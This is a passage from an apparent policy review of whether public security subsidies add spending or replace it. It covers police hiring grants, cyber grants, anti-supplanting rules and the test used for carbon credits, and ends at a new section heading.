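Ireland supported small and medium-sized firms in two stages. First, a firm could hire an expert to review its security for €3,000, of which the government paid 80%. The firm could then apply for a grant to cover 80% of the cost of the improvements the expert recommended. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre awarded 50 of these improvement grants from 116 applications in three rounds, for a total of €1.74 million, or about €35,000 each (NCSC 2026).

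The NCSC concluded that the grants had improved the security of all 50 firms. Its evaluation lists the recipients, the amounts and examples of the work, but includes no survey and no test of the firms' defences. The improvements may well have been real, but the evaluation does not show that they were additional, because it includes no estimate of what the firms would have done without the money.

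The share of the cost that the grants covered limits how much security spending they could have added. If they paid exactly 80%, the projects cost €2.18 million and the firms contributed about €436,000. Each euro of grant then added €1.25 of security spending if the firms would otherwise have made none of the improvements, €0.63 if they would have made half of them, and nothing if they would have made them all. These figures assume that the firms did not change the rest of their security spending.

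A firm that learns of a serious weakness from the subsidised expert review may pay to fix it even if the government rejects its application for an improvement grant. The grant would then add little, although the review might have added a lot, at a public cost of only €2,400. But if firms cannot afford the repairs themselves, the review may achieve little without the grant.

Ireland is unusually well placed to find out whether its grants made firms do more, because every applicant for an improvement grant had to have a review first. The NCSC could count how many of the recommended improvements the firms behind the 66 unsuccessful applications made at their own expense. It would have to account for firms that applied again in a later round, and for the possibility that rejected firms were already less committed to security. But the reviews would give it the same kind of starting point for funded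 and rejected firms.

### Nonprofits and places of worship

These evaluations all concern business support, so they provide little evidence about grants to nonprofits. In the United States, the Nonprofit Security Grant Program pays for cameras, gates and other protection for organisations at high risk of attack. The British government funds protective security at places of worship. It is still unclear how much either programme adds to what these organisations would have spent anyway.

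Some of the reasons to expect additionality at small firms also apply to nonprofits. A small congregation may have no security budget to cut and no way to borrow. But nonprofits can also raise money from donors, and Gayle found that a grant can increase or reduce what donors give. This makes it harder to judge what nonprofits would have done without the grant.

Suppose a synagogue needs $50,000 for cameras and stronger doors and cannot afford them from its ordinary income. If it would have raised the money through an appeal to its members, a $50,000 grant adds nothing to spending on security. The members keep their money or give it to another cause. If the appeal would have raised only $10,000, the grant adds $40,000, and the ratio of added spending to grant money is 0.8. An evaluator who asks only whether the synagogue could have paid from its ordinary income would get the same answer in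 both cases.

As with firms, a rising threat can make a grant look more effective than it is. An attack on a similar building may lead a mosque or synagogue to apply for a grant and its members to donate more for security.

### A Dutch experiment with a control group

Researchers can study small firms' security without relying only on what the firms report. In a Dutch project described by the crime prevention centre CCV (2023), researchers ran automated scans for weaknesses in the systems of 1,975 businesses. They then sent tailored advice to 1,399 of the businesses and used the other 576 as a control group.

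The researchers also varied the wording of the advice. One version appealed to what other businesses do, another to the regret an owner might feel after an attack, and a third used neither message. They could therefore test whether advice helped at all and whether it mattered how they described the risk.

This was in-kind support rather than a grant, so the experiment cannot show how much private spending a subsidy adds or replaces. But repeat scans could detect whether businesses had fixed weaknesses, whatever their owners said, and the control group could show how many businesses fixed them without advice. A scan would miss measures such as staff training, and would not show whether a business had cut other security spending to pay for the repair.

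## Does public spending on policing displace local and private security spending?

Governments have kept counts of police officers and recorded crimes for decades, so researchers can test public spending on policing in ways they cannot yet test security grants to firms. They study whether a city spends less of its own money on police when the national government pays it to hire them, and whether households and companies buy less protection for themselves when the public pays for more police.

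### American grants for hiring police

In 1994 the US Congress set up the Community Oriented Policing Services programme (COPS) to put 100,000 more officers on the street. *COPS and crime* (Evans and Owens, 2007) reports that the programme offered up to 75% of the cost of a new officer for three years and awarded almost $5 billion for 64,000 officers.

Economic theory suggests that federal grants for local policing should add little to police spending. Payne (2009), in *Does Government Funding Change Behavior?*, explains that a city presumably already has the police budget its voters want. A federal grant makes the city only a little richer, so it wants only slightly more policing. By one estimate that Payne cites, spending on the subsidised service should rise by only 5% to 10% of the grant. That is an additionality ratio of 0.05 to 0.1 if the federal grant counts as the public money and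 the city as the recipient. Most studies have found that spending on the service rises by much more than this, which economists call the "flypaper effect". Payne argues that many of these studies were misleading, because voters who care about a problem tend to support both federal and local spending on it.

Evans and Owens studied 2,074 cities from 1990 to 2001. *More COPS, Less Crime* (Mello, 2018) reports their finding that police forces grew by 0.7 officers for each officer the COPS programme funded. The other 0.3 replaced officers whom cities would have employed anyway.

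The spending ratio is higher than 0.7 because cities had to contribute. If an officer costs $60,000 a year and the grant pays $45,000, adding 0.7 officers raises police spending by $42,000, which is 0.93 of the grant. The city's own spending falls by only $3,000, although almost a third of the funded officers were not additional.

Mello criticises earlier studies of these grants for lacking a clear control group. Officials may also have sent the money to cities that needed it most or seemed most likely to succeed. The next round of grants allowed a better test.

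### The 2009 awards

Congress had almost stopped funding the hiring grants by 2005 but revived them in 2009 with $1 billion from that year's economic stimulus. The new grants paid an entry-level officer's full salary and benefits for three years. Applicants asked for $8 billion, according to *Policing and Crime*, a conference paper on the competition. The COPS office scored applicants on crime and financial need and funded those with the highest scores first.

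Mello used difference-in-differences to compare changes in 4,327 cities above and below the cutoff. Almost every city above it won a grant and none below it did. He chose this method over a standard regression discontinuity design because cities just above the cutoff were larger and had higher unemployment than those just below. He first checked that police numbers and crime had followed similar trends in both groups before 2009.

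Relative to cities below the cutoff, police numbers in cities above it rose by about 3.2%, and the cost of crime to victims fell by about 3.5%. The estimates were similar, though less precise, when Mello used only cities close to the cutoff. Police forces in the winning cities grew only slightly. Most of the difference came from cities without grants, which cut their forces sharply during the recession, so comparing a winning city with the previous year would have missed most of the effect.

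The average grant funded 1.7 officers per 10,000 residents. Mello estimates that a grant raised the force by about 0.97 officers per 10,000 residents in 2010, or 0.57 per officer funded. His average for 2009 to 2014, which includes years after the grants had run out, implies 0.48 per officer funded.

Two other estimates use different data. Weisburst, whose work Mello summarises, studied grants from 1994 to 2014 and found 0.65 extra officers per funded officer. Koper and colleagues found 0.73 in an analysis of about 12,000 police departments in the 1990s. The ratios below count only salaries and benefits, and assume that grants paid 75% of them before 2009 and all of them in 2009:

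| Study | Officers added per officer funded | Additionality ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Koper and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Evans and Owens | 0.7 | 0.93 |
| Weisburst | 0.65 | 0.65 to 0.87 |
| Mello, for 2010 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The last ratio would be higher if each extra officer also led the city to spend more on cars, equipment and supervision. Mello cites a full cost of about $130,000 a year per officer, nearly twice the $67,000 that the grants paid. Using the full cost would raise the ratio to 1.1. But he found no measurable increase in police spending in the cities for which he had budget data. The grants were worth only about $10 per resident a year, so a real increase could have been too small to detect in those data, but they provide no evidence for the higher figure.

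Studies that used regression discontinuity found smaller effects. According to Mello, Cook, Kapustin and colleagues estimated a 2.1% rise in police numbers at the cutoff in *The Effects of COPS Office Funding on Sworn Force Levels, Crime, and Arrests*. *Policing and Crime* reports a 0.8% increase in police spending per head. The funded officers equalled about 6% of a typical grant winner's force, so both figures suggest that cities used much of the grant money to replace their own spending.

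Mello also measured outcomes, which most research on security subsidies does not do. He estimates that each extra officer reduced the cost of crime to victims by $352,000 a year, while the programme needed a reduction of $185,000 per officer to cover its costs. It could therefore have been good value even if almost half of the funded officers were not additional. That conclusion is uncertain, because the lower end of his confidence interval is $54,000 and his estimated effect on crime is large compared with most other research. The effect was greatest in the cities that suffered most in the recession, which Mello suggests had too few police because they were short of money.

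### The case that cities supplanted the money

The best-known claim of full crowding out comes from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. In *Impact Evaluation of COPS Grants in Large Cities*, Muhlhausen (2006) followed 58 cities from 1990 to 1999 and estimated how police spending per resident varied with their grants, after adjusting for crime, revenue, population and lasting differences between cities. An extra dollar of hiring grants was associated with 12.5 cents less police spending. Muhlhausen concluded that cities had used federal money to replace their own.

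His estimate is too imprecise to support that conclusion. The standard error is 55 cents, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of $1.20 to a rise of 95 cents. Muhlhausen also acknowledges that it is unclear whether the cities' reported spending included the grants. The answer changes the ratio completely:

| Did reported police spending include the grants? | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
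| Yes | −0.13 | −1.20 to 0.95 |
| No | 0.88 | −0.20 to 1.95 |

If the spending figures included the grants, the estimate suggests slightly more than full crowding out. If they did not, cities left their own spending almost unchanged.

The study also has no real control group, since Oklahoma City was the only one of the 58 cities to receive no grants. Muhlhausen had to compare cities that received more money with cities that received less, and a city may seek more federal help when its own budget is about to shrink. He found it puzzling that cities did not spend more of their own money, even though most grants required them to pay 25% of the cost. But because the grants were capped, this requirement changes little for a city that already planned to hire as many officers as the grant would cover.

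Other estimates for large cities disagree. Muhlhausen reports that Evans and Owens, in an earlier version of their paper, found 0.95 extra officers per funded officer in cities with more than 250,000 people. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found no statistically significant effect on officer numbers in cities with more than 150,000. Even so, *More COPS*, a Brookings policy brief, cites both the GAO and Evans and Owens in arguing that the programme put more police on the street.

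Muhlhausen also relies on audits by the Justice Department's Inspector General, who examined 35 of the 57 cities with grants. Nine had used hiring grants to replace local money, which the rules forbid. Newark, which was supposed to hire 249 officers, cut its force by 142. The audits show that some cities broke the rules, but not how many officers the cities would have employed without the grants. Newark might have made deeper cuts without its grant, and a city that passed its audit might have planned to hire the officers anyway.

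The effect may also have faded when the grants ended. In a national survey that Muhlhausen cites, 37% of recipients expected to keep their new officers with money saved when other officers left, and 20% expected to cut other positions. Either choice would move the force back towards its original size, even if the grant-funded officers stayed.

### Homeland security grants to American states

Critics also say that states have used the homeland security grants they have received since September 2001 to buy equipment and pay staff that they would have funded themselves. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence on police hiring. Every state receives a share of the money, so researchers cannot compare funded states with unfunded ones. Few states had a homeland security budget before 2001, and states now spread the spending across police, fire, health and emergency departments, so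 it is hard to tell how much of their own money they spend.

Payne's warning about shared causes applies here too. A terrorist attack can lead both Congress and state legislatures to spend more, which would hide any crowding out. Neither the programme's critics nor its defenders can give a credible ratio for these grants.

### Why equipment may be harder to divert than cash

Since 1997 the US Defense Department has given police forces surplus military equipment through its 1033 programme. By 2014 it had transferred more than $5.2 billion of goods, from armoured vehicles and rifles to clothing and first aid kits. *Do In-Kind Grants Stick?* (Bruce, Carruthers and colleagues, 2019) examined whether county governments cut police spending after their sheriffs received this equipment. It found no evidence of such cuts, which would mean a ratio of about 1 if the equipment is counted at its full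 value.

Bruce and colleagues give several reasons why a county might not offset a gift of equipment as it would a gift of cash:

- Police forces may not sell the equipment or pass it to another agency, so they cannot turn it into money for something else.
- The police chief can request it on a short form without a signature from any county official. The people who set the police budget may not know about the gift and so have no occasion to cut the budget in response.
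- Some of it is equipment that the force would rarely have bought, so there is little existing spending to replace.
- A large vehicle may need a garage, a diesel mechanic and trained drivers, which gives the force a reason to ask for more money.

These reasons apply to some items in the programme more than others. A force that receives free military trousers can buy fewer uniforms. The secrecy also has a drawback, because the officials who would normally decide whether an armoured vehicle is worth maintaining may never get to consider it.

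The main statistical result rules out a fall of more than 0.026% in police spending for each 1% increase in equipment, but this can still allow a cut larger than the value of the added equipment. For a county that spends $10 million a year on police and receives equipment worth $100,000, a 1% increase in equipment is worth $1,000, while 0.026% of the police budget is $2,600. Nationally, the equipment was worth about $290 million a year, while local governments spend more than $87 billion a year on police, according to Mello.

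Bruce and colleagues also ran a second analysis because some sheriffs may both seek more equipment and win larger budgets. They used changes in the national supply of surplus goods, for example after American forces withdrew from Iraq, and differences in how easily counties could obtain them. Those estimates were less precise but suggested crowding in. Together, the two analyses make heavy crowding out less likely, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how much local spending changes per dollar of equipment.

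### Do people buy less protection when there are more police?

Private security is too large to ignore when judging public protection. In 1970, American businesses and other private buyers spent at least $3.3 billion on it, two-thirds as much as the public sector spent, according to *An Analysis of Firm Demand for Protection Against Crime*. Clotfelter was among the first economists to analyse the choice between public and private protection, in *Public Services, Private Substitutes, and the Demand for Protection against Crime* (1977).

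The early theory treated public and private protection as substitutes. Suppose a shop has a 4% chance each year of a burglary that would cost it £10,000, and window bars would halve that chance. The bars save the owner £200 a year on average, so they are worth buying at £150 a year. If more police patrols reduce the chance to 2% without bars, the bars save only £100 a year, and the owner no longer buys them.

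Other precautions complement policing, so each makes the other more valuable. A burglar alarm achieves little if nobody responds to it. When thieves broke into a vault in London's Hatton Garden in 2015, an alarm went off, but the police did not come. More police could therefore lead people to buy fewer window bars and more alarms, so the effect on total private spending is unclear from theory alone.

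Mongrain and Pazzona (2026), in *Private and Public Security*, measured how public policing affects private security in England and Wales from 2009 to 2019, when government austerity cut police numbers more in some areas than in others. They compared the number of officers in each area with the number of private security licences, which people need for jobs such as guarding.

Rising crime can lead an area to want both more police and more guards, so simply comparing the two would be misleading. Mongrain and Pazzona therefore used two sources of police funding as instruments: national grants and the precept, which households pay for policing through council tax.

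For each police officer that an area lost, the number of private security licences rose by 0.52. For every £1 the government saved on officers, private spending on security rose by about 41p, so total spending on protection fell by about 59p. If the effect is the same in the other direction, £1 of extra police spending would add about 59p to total spending, because private buyers would spend about 41p less.

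Private security may well respond less when police numbers rise. A company that hired guards when police numbers fell may keep them when officers return, because it has signed a contract or its staff have come to expect them. The money figure also depends on what a guard costs. If it follows from the number of licences, it implies that a guard costs about 79% as much as an officer. If a guard costs half as much as an officer, private spending would rise by 26p for each £1 saved and the ratio would be 0.74. A licence also shows only that someone is allowed to work in private security, not how many hours they work.

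The instruments are also open to objections. Areas that depend heavily on national grants may have lost youth clubs and other public services at the same time, and those losses could have increased crime and the demand for guards. That would make the estimated crowding out too large. The precept could cause the opposite error, since residents who worry about crime may accept a higher charge and also pay for more private security. The estimates come from a recent working paper, so other researchers have had little time to test how much these problems matter.

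The average relationship reverses in richer and more unequal areas, where police and private security rose and fell together. Extra police spending there would therefore have a ratio above 1. One possible reason is that wealthy households and businesses buy more alarms and monitoring, which depend on a police response. Officials who based a subsidy programme on the national average could expect crowding out in areas where public protection encourages private spending.

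An earlier version (Mongrain 2024, in *Public Policing and Private Security*) reported that visible police patrols crowded out every type of private security job. In the 2026 version, the effect is concentrated in jobs that resemble police work. The newer result is more plausible, because a guard who patrols a shopping street is a closer substitute for a police officer than someone who watches camera screens.

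Private security may not do the same job as the police, even where one closely replaces the other. Mongrain and Pazzona found that police reduce all types of crime while private security reduces only property crime. *Private Security and Deterrence* reports a similar gap on American college campuses, where private police deterred crime about as well as public police but there was no evidence that ordinary guards did. Grunwald, Rappaport and Berg, in *Private Security and Public Police*, show that the two workforces are largely separate, so moving from public to private security largely changes who does the work. Extra police may therefore add more to safety than the ratio of 0.59 suggests, because the private spending they displace was less effective.

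### Stopping attackers or sending them next door

Spending on protection can rise without reducing total harm if attackers move to other targets. The economists Hui-wen Koo and Ivan Png analysed deterrence and diversion in 1994. Whether a precaution deters attackers or diverts them depends largely on whether they can see it in advance.

Suppose ten similar warehouses have ten burglaries a year between them, and the burglars take £40,000 each time. One owner spends £25,000 a year on a guard, and the burglars avoid that warehouse. This saves its owner an average of £40,000 a year, but the burglars still carry out ten burglaries, so the other nine owners bear the extra loss. Together, the ten owners still lose £400,000 a year to burglary, and they now also spend £25,000 on the guard.

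If a government grant paid for the guard and the owner would not have hired one otherwise, the grant would have a ratio of 1 but would not reduce total theft. An evaluator who looked only at the guarded warehouse would see burglaries fall from one a year to none and call the grant a success.

Hidden precautions can protect owners who haven't bought them. If three of the ten warehouses contain concealed tracking devices and burglars don't know which, every break-in carries a 30% risk of leading the police to the burglars. Some may give up, which protects all ten owners. Because much of the benefit goes to others, owners will tend to buy too few devices. In 1998 Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt measured this benefit to others from LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps the police find stolen cars. A subsidy for hidden precautions has less private spending to displace than one for visible guards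 and is more likely to reduce crime overall.

Diversion is rarely complete, because the next target may be further away or less valuable. It can also reduce harm if it moves an attacker from a target where a successful attack would do enormous harm to one where it would do little. But evaluators cannot tell whether a grant to a single site reduced total harm unless they also check what happened at other sites.

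### What carries over to free testing and threat intelligence

A government can help companies in kind by testing their defences or sharing its intelligence on attackers. None of the policing studies measured such help, and a company differs from a county government in ways that affect the result. The research on surplus equipment is still the closest comparison.

Like a sheriff given an armoured vehicle, a company given a security test cannot resell it, but the company can cancel a test it was going to buy. Suppose it pays for two tests a year at $200,000 each, and the government provides a third that is just as good. If the company then drops one of its own, it still gets two tests a year and the ratio is 0, even though the government gave it no cash. If the government testers use secret knowledge of a foreign agency's methods, no commercial test can fully replace theirs, and the company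 has more reason to keep both of its own.

A lack of budget oversight may have protected sheriffs' budgets, but it is less likely to protect a company security team's, because the finance department can ask what help the team gets for free and reduce its budget accordingly. But a test that reveals a serious weakness can lead the company to spend more on fixing it, much as a donated truck can require a mechanic. If the company ignores the testers' report, the test adds no spending or protection.

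The COPS results carry over less directly to companies, because a city answers to voters and must balance police against schools and roads, while a company answers to its owners. But a subsidy for security staff would have the same problem as a subsidy for police, because the company can claim for people it already planned to hire.

The British findings apply best to public action that reduces the threat to everyone, such as arresting members of a hacking group. That could lead companies to spend less on their own defences, just as extra police seem to reduce the demand for guards. Threat intelligence is different because companies can also use it to decide where to spend. A firm that learns which of its systems a foreign agency is attacking might cancel $3 million of work elsewhere and spend $1 million on those systems. If the intelligence cost the government $500,000, total spending would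 fall by $1.5 million and the ratio would be −3, even though the firm might be much harder to attack.

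## Can rules make a subsidy pay only for what would not have happened anyway?

Many subsidy programmes have rules to stop recipients from claiming for people they already planned to hire. Some rules compare a recipient's spending with an earlier year or require recipients to contribute their own money. Others require officials to judge what the recipient would have done without the subsidy. The evidence on whether these rules work comes from schools, police forces, wind farms and household appliances rather than private security.

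### Bans on supplanting

US grant law calls it "supplanting" when a recipient replaces its own money with federal money. The Nonprofit Security Grant Program and the police hiring grants both forbid it. Title I, a federal programme that has supported schools with many poor pupils since 1965, has had the same ban since 1970. Congress added it after investigators reported that school districts were treating the money as general income.

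*Fiscal requirements* (2023), the section of the U.S. Code that governs this money, sets two conditions for districts. They must keep up their own spending, a rule known as maintenance of effort, and they may use the grant only to add to "the funds that would, in the absence of such Federal funds, be made available". Federal grants for vocational education carry the same two conditions.

The supplanting ban is worded in terms of what would have happened without the grant, but the compliance test covers only how a district divides its money among schools. Since 2015, a district has had to show that its method gives each Title I school as much state and local money as it would get outside the programme. This stops the district from taking local money away from schools that receive the grant, but not from raising less in local taxes and spending less on every school.

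Before 2015, auditors presumed that a school district was supplanting, or replacing its own spending with the grant, if it used the grant for something it had paid for itself the year before. A district could avoid this presumption by spending the grant on a new reading programme and dropping its plan to expand an old one.

The maintenance-of-effort rule is easier to check but still allows a lot of crowding out. A district generally passes if its own spending is at least 90% of the previous year's. Suppose a district spent $100 million of its own money last year, would have spent $104 million this year and receives a new grant of $8 million. It can cut its own spending to $96 million, which leaves total spending at the planned $104 million. The additionality ratio is 0, but the district's own spending is still $6 million above the $90 million floor.

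The federal government can also waive the rule. The South Dakota Department of Education's *MOE overview* lists the grounds, which include natural disasters and a steep fall in a district's financial resources. Without waivers, the rule would take money away from districts that had just become poorer. But an official who grants a waiver has to judge whether the district would have cut its budget anyway, a judgement the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

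In *Do Federal Grants Boost School Spending?* (2004), the economist Nora Gordon tested whether districts replaced their own money with Title I grants. These grants depend on census counts of poor children, so they jump when the government switches to a new census. Gordon found that state and local funding did not change at first after these jumps, which means a ratio of about 1. Within three years, however, local governments had offset much of the change in their grants, even though the supplanting ban and the maintenance-of-effort rule were in force.

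In a later study of the American South in the 1960s, Gordon, Elizabeth Cascio and Sarah Reber found that Title I raised school spending by roughly half of the grant. Where districts had little local money to withdraw, spending rose by nearly the full amount. Neither study compares similar districts with and without the rules, so the two cannot show how much more local money the grants would have replaced without them. But Gordon's earlier result suggests an auditor who checks only the first year will miss much of the replacement.

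### What auditors found in police grants

In 1999 the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General summarised 149 audits of COPS police hiring grants and related awards, worth $511 million in total. It found signs of supplanting at 60 of the 147 grantees it had examined for this, or 41%:

| Sign of supplanting | Grantees |
|---|---|
| Did not meet the requirement to provide matching funds | 35 |
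| Budgeted for fewer local positions after receiving the grant | 27 |
| Did not fill vacancies promptly | 22 |
| Used the grant to pay officers already on the force | 7 |

The rows add up to 91 because some grantees showed more than one sign. Leaving out missing matching funds, which may not count as supplanting, between 27 and 56 grantees (18% to 38%) showed at least one of the other signs.

The 41% does not describe the programme as a whole, because the audited grantees were not a random sample. Of the 149 audits, 103 began with a referral from the COPS office, which had referred grantees it considered risky, or from the office that managed the grants' finances. The auditors reported similar results for the other 46, which they chose themselves, but not entirely at random.

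According to the Office of the Inspector General, the COPS office also disputed every supplanting finding, but only after learning that the auditors would publish a summary. The department then hired a mediator, who reviewed a sample of 40 findings of all kinds. The Inspector General later testified that in the vast majority of these cases, either the mediator or the COPS office itself concluded that the grantee had broken the grant's conditions.

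The dispute was possible because each sign has an innocent explanation. A city may leave a post vacant because it cannot find a suitable recruit, or budget for fewer officers because its tax revenue has collapsed. A city that uses a grant for officers it had already planned to hire is harder to catch, because it will have no cuts or vacancies.

The rule relied on a comparison with past staffing, so auditors also depended on grantees to record the figures at the time. Each police force had to report how many officers it was authorised to employ in the year before its first grant, and then report each year whether it had cut locally funded positions. But 106 of the 140 grantees checked on this point had filed progress reports late or not at all.

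### Matching funds and credits for extra spending

A firm that was already going to pay for a whole project can meet a matching requirement without spending more, as the British investment subsidies showed. The police auditors tried to address this problem by checking whether a city had already budgeted its matching money for law enforcement. If it had, the match was not new money. This is a better test than a receipt, although a city that expects a grant can leave the money out of its budget until the award arrives.

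Paying only for spending above a base avoids subsidising the recipient's existing budget, if the base is right. The United States tried this with its research tax credit in 1981. A company could deduct from its tax bill 25% of its R&D spending above its average for the previous three years.

That design was flawed because extra spending in one year reduced a company's credit in the next three. Suppose a company whose R&D spending was growing every year spent an extra $1 million in one year. It received an extra $250,000 of credit, but the spending raised its three-year average by $333,000 in each of the next three years, which cut its credit by $83,000 each time. After three years, the company had lost the whole $250,000 and had gained only from having the money early. At an interest rate of 10%, that gain was worth about $43,000, so a 25% credit had the effect of a credit of about 4%.

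In 1989 Congress tied the base to the share of sales that a company had spent on research in the mid-1980s. Extra research no longer raised the company's future base, but the base gradually became a worse estimate of what the company would have spent without the credit. Many companies now use a simpler credit of 14% on spending above half of their average for the previous three years. A company that spends a steady $100 million a year receives $7 million without increasing its spending. If it spends an extra $1 million, it still loses half of the resulting credit over the next three years, because the extra spending raises its average.

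### Why past spending makes a poor baseline

Maintenance-of-effort clauses and incremental credits both use past spending to estimate what an organisation would have spent without the subsidy, which is difficult for security budgets. The estimate is too low if a growing threat would have led the organisation to spend more than last year anyway, and too high if the organisation would otherwise have made cuts, as cities without the 2009 police grants did.

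A historic base also rewards organisations that were slow to protect themselves. Suppose two similar firms each need to spend $10 million a year on security. The first already does, while the second spends $2 million. A subsidy for spending above last year's level pays the second firm to catch up and gives the first nothing. That may be the cheapest way to buy extra security this year, but firms that expect another round will have a reason to delay their own spending. A new firm has no past spending, so officials have to invent a base for it.

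Recipients can also change the base before anyone measures it. An extreme case comes from the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations programme that awarded carbon credits for cutting emissions in developing countries. Some refrigerant factories in China and Russia earned credits by destroying a by-product that is also a potent greenhouse gas. *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that these factories ran overtime to produce more of the gas, because the credits for destroying it were worth much more than the refrigerant. A firm could similarly lower its base for a security subsidy by postponing purchases during the base year or recording them as ordinary IT costs until the subsidy begins.

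### Applying before the work starts

European Union law restricts subsidies to companies but exempts many kinds that meet certain conditions. One condition, in Article 6 of the General Block Exemption Regulation, is that the aid has an "incentive effect", which requires the company to apply in writing before work on the project starts. Work starts when the company begins construction or makes its first binding order for equipment, whichever comes first. Buying land, obtaining permits and commissioning feasibility studies do not count as starting work.

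If companies must apply for aid before committing to a project, an auditor can check compliance by comparing the dates of the application and the first contract. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to an Estonian bakery that had signed a contract for a production line before asking for aid. The court ruled that aid has no incentive effect if the company has already made a firm commitment to the project, and that national authorities must recover such aid on their own initiative.

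The rule excludes projects that are already under way, but a company that has already decided to go ahead can apply first and sign the contracts afterwards. In security, the delay may do harm, because a firm that discovers a serious weakness can get a subsidy for fixing it only if it waits to start the work until it has applied.

EU law therefore requires more evidence from large companies. When a government gives one of them aid outside a general scheme, it must check that the company's documents show the aid will materially increase the project's scope, cost or speed. For regional investment aid, the documents must show that the company would otherwise have invested elsewhere or not at all. In the largest cases, the European Commission looks for papers that the company wrote for its own use, such as board presentations and internal business plans. A company can still commission a paper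 that makes the unsubsidised option look unattractive, but it would have to do so early, and its directors might then base decisions on misleading figures.

EU rules exempt aid of up to €300,000 per company over three years from this procedure, and the Finnish, Dutch and Irish security grants were all small enough to qualify. The 2024 Dutch scheme reversed the usual order by requiring firms to buy the product before they applied.

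### Judging need in Britain and the United States

Britain replaced the EU rules with the Subsidy Control Act 2022, which leaves public authorities to assess their own subsidies against a list of principles. The Department for Business and Trade's *Subsidy control principles assessment guide for Subsidies or Schemes of Interest* sets out the two principles that concern additionality. Under Principle C, a subsidy should change the recipient's behaviour in a way that would not happen without it. Under Principle D, a subsidy should not normally compensate for "costs the beneficiary would have funded in the absence of any subsidy".

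In its *Subsidy Control Statutory Guidance*, the UK government gives authorities several ways to apply these principles:

- The baseline is what would probably happen in the future without the subsidy, which may differ from the present situation.
- A project that has already started would struggle to qualify.
- Authorities should generally not pay for everyday costs such as rent and personnel.
- If the recipient needs the project to meet a legal or contractual obligation, it would probably go ahead regardless.
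- A scheme should exclude any group of recipients that officials can tell in advance is unlikely to change its behaviour.

Asking whether applicants are already obliged to do the work is useful for security, because an official can check a regulation or a customer's contract without relying on the applicant's account of its plans. This question would have raised doubts about paying for work that Finnish firms soon had to do under NIS2. The advice against subsidising everyday costs such as personnel fits security less well, since guards and analysts may be what an organisation lacks. The UK government allows exceptions when such spending directly serves the subsidy's purpose. It also counts making a project happen significantly earlier as additionality, if the authority can justify paying for the speed.

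Officials need information from the applicant to answer most of the remaining questions, and the UK government warns that applicants may have an incentive to slant it. One remedy it suggests is to make firms bid for the subsidy and choose those that need the least. Competition can keep a firm from asking for far more than it needs, but a firm that needs no subsidy can underbid one that does. There is also little competition when only one or two recipients are possible.

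The Competition and Markets Authority's Subsidy Advice Unit (SAU) reviews the largest British subsidies. *Analysis of SAU Reports* (2026) counts the weaknesses the unit found in 116 assessments. About 30% of the reports on government departments, and about 50% to 70% of those on other public bodies, raised a main concern about how the subsidy would change the recipient's behaviour. Fewer, around 20% to 30%, raised one about costs that the recipient would have funded anyway. These percentages reflect how well officials argued their case, so they do not show how many subsidies were additional.

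*The Subsidy Control Act, three years on*, by the consultants Middleton, Lopes and colleagues, reports that the CMA's wider review found most authorities assessed a subsidy late, usually after choosing the recipient. By then an official has a reason to find the project additional. Authorities also have no routine duty to monitor what happens afterwards, so a mistaken assessment may never be discovered. The government has since rejected calls for an independent body to review subsidies in advance, according to the lawyer Fiona Beattie. The principles may not apply to some security subsidies at all, because the *Subsidy Control Act 2022* contains an exemption for national security.

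The United States faced the same problem with much larger sums under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided $39 billion in incentives for semiconductor manufacturing. The Commerce Department asked applicants for detailed financial projections and an explanation of how the money would lead to investment that would not otherwise take place in the United States. It said it wanted awards to be no larger than necessary.

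A company could make a project look more in need of a subsidy by forecasting low profits. To discourage this, the department required recipients of more than $150 million in direct funding to share part of any returns that exceeded their own projections by an agreed margin. But even an honest forecast does not show whether the company would have gone ahead without the subsidy. The chipmaker TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021, more than a year before Congress funded the incentives, and in 2024 it won up to $6.6 billion for that factory and two others. The EU's rule on starting dates would have raised an obvious objection to subsidizing the first factory. TSMC might reply that it started early because it expected a subsidy, and an official has no way to verify that.

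### Indian wind farms that passed the test

The Clean Development Mechanism offers the best evidence of how a test based on financial projections works in practice. Developers earned credits for projects such as wind farms and sold the credits to polluters in industrialised countries, who could then emit more. To qualify, a developer had to show that the project's rate of return would fall below a benchmark without the credits and exceed it with them. The developer's national government, an accredited outside evaluator and the programme's Executive Board all had to approve the application.

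Calel and colleagues studied 1,346 Indian wind farms built between 1992 and 2013, of which 476 had passed. They compared projects with each other instead of recalculating rates of return. They looked for pairs from the same state and year in which the subsidised wind farm was larger, windier and closer to the electricity grid than one built without credits. The subsidised wind farm in such a pair would almost certainly have been worth building without credits, since a developer had built the worse one without them.

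For example, in 2011 a developer completed a 91.8-megawatt wind farm at Jangi, in Gujarat, that was subsidised with credits. In the same year, another developer completed a 7.5-megawatt wind farm ten miles away without credits, on a less windy site three miles further from the nearest substation. Calel and colleagues found a worse wind farm built nearby without credits for 257 of the 476 subsidised wind farms. These 257 received 52% of the credits for Indian wind power. The share of credits that went to wind farms that would have been built anyway is probably higher than 52%, since a wind farm may not have needed credits even if no worse one was built nearby without them.

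The argument assumes that nothing else made the subsidised projects less profitable. Calel and colleagues checked this in several ways, including comparisons within the same village and among similar types of developer, and the result held. They also examined about 200 approved projects that they could not match to a finished wind farm. Developers may have abandoned some of these as unprofitable. Only 6.8% of the unmatched projects were better than an unsubsidised neighbour on all three measures, which suggests that the method does not classify every project as wasteful.

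The selection process did worse than chance at avoiding these clearly unnecessary cases, which received fewer credits in 996 of 1,000 simulated lotteries among the same wind farms. Calel and colleagues suggest that Indian officials favoured projects that would contribute most to development, which tended to be large wind farms in good locations. The Executive Board had neither the resources nor the political freedom to reject many of these projects.

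These figures do not give an additionality ratio, because the credits covered only part of each project's cost. If they covered a tenth of the cost, and every project outside the 52% depended on them, each dollar of credits would have added $4.80 of investment in wind power. A security agency might be very pleased with that ratio. The same result is a failure for a carbon market, because every credit for a project that would have gone ahead anyway allows a polluter to emit another tonne of carbon dioxide. How much waste is acceptable therefore depends on its consequences.

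The programme has ended, but the additionality test is still in use. According to the development economics site VoxDev, the Paris Agreement's carbon market and new schemes in China and India all permit trading under similar rules.

### Thresholds that reveal who needed the money

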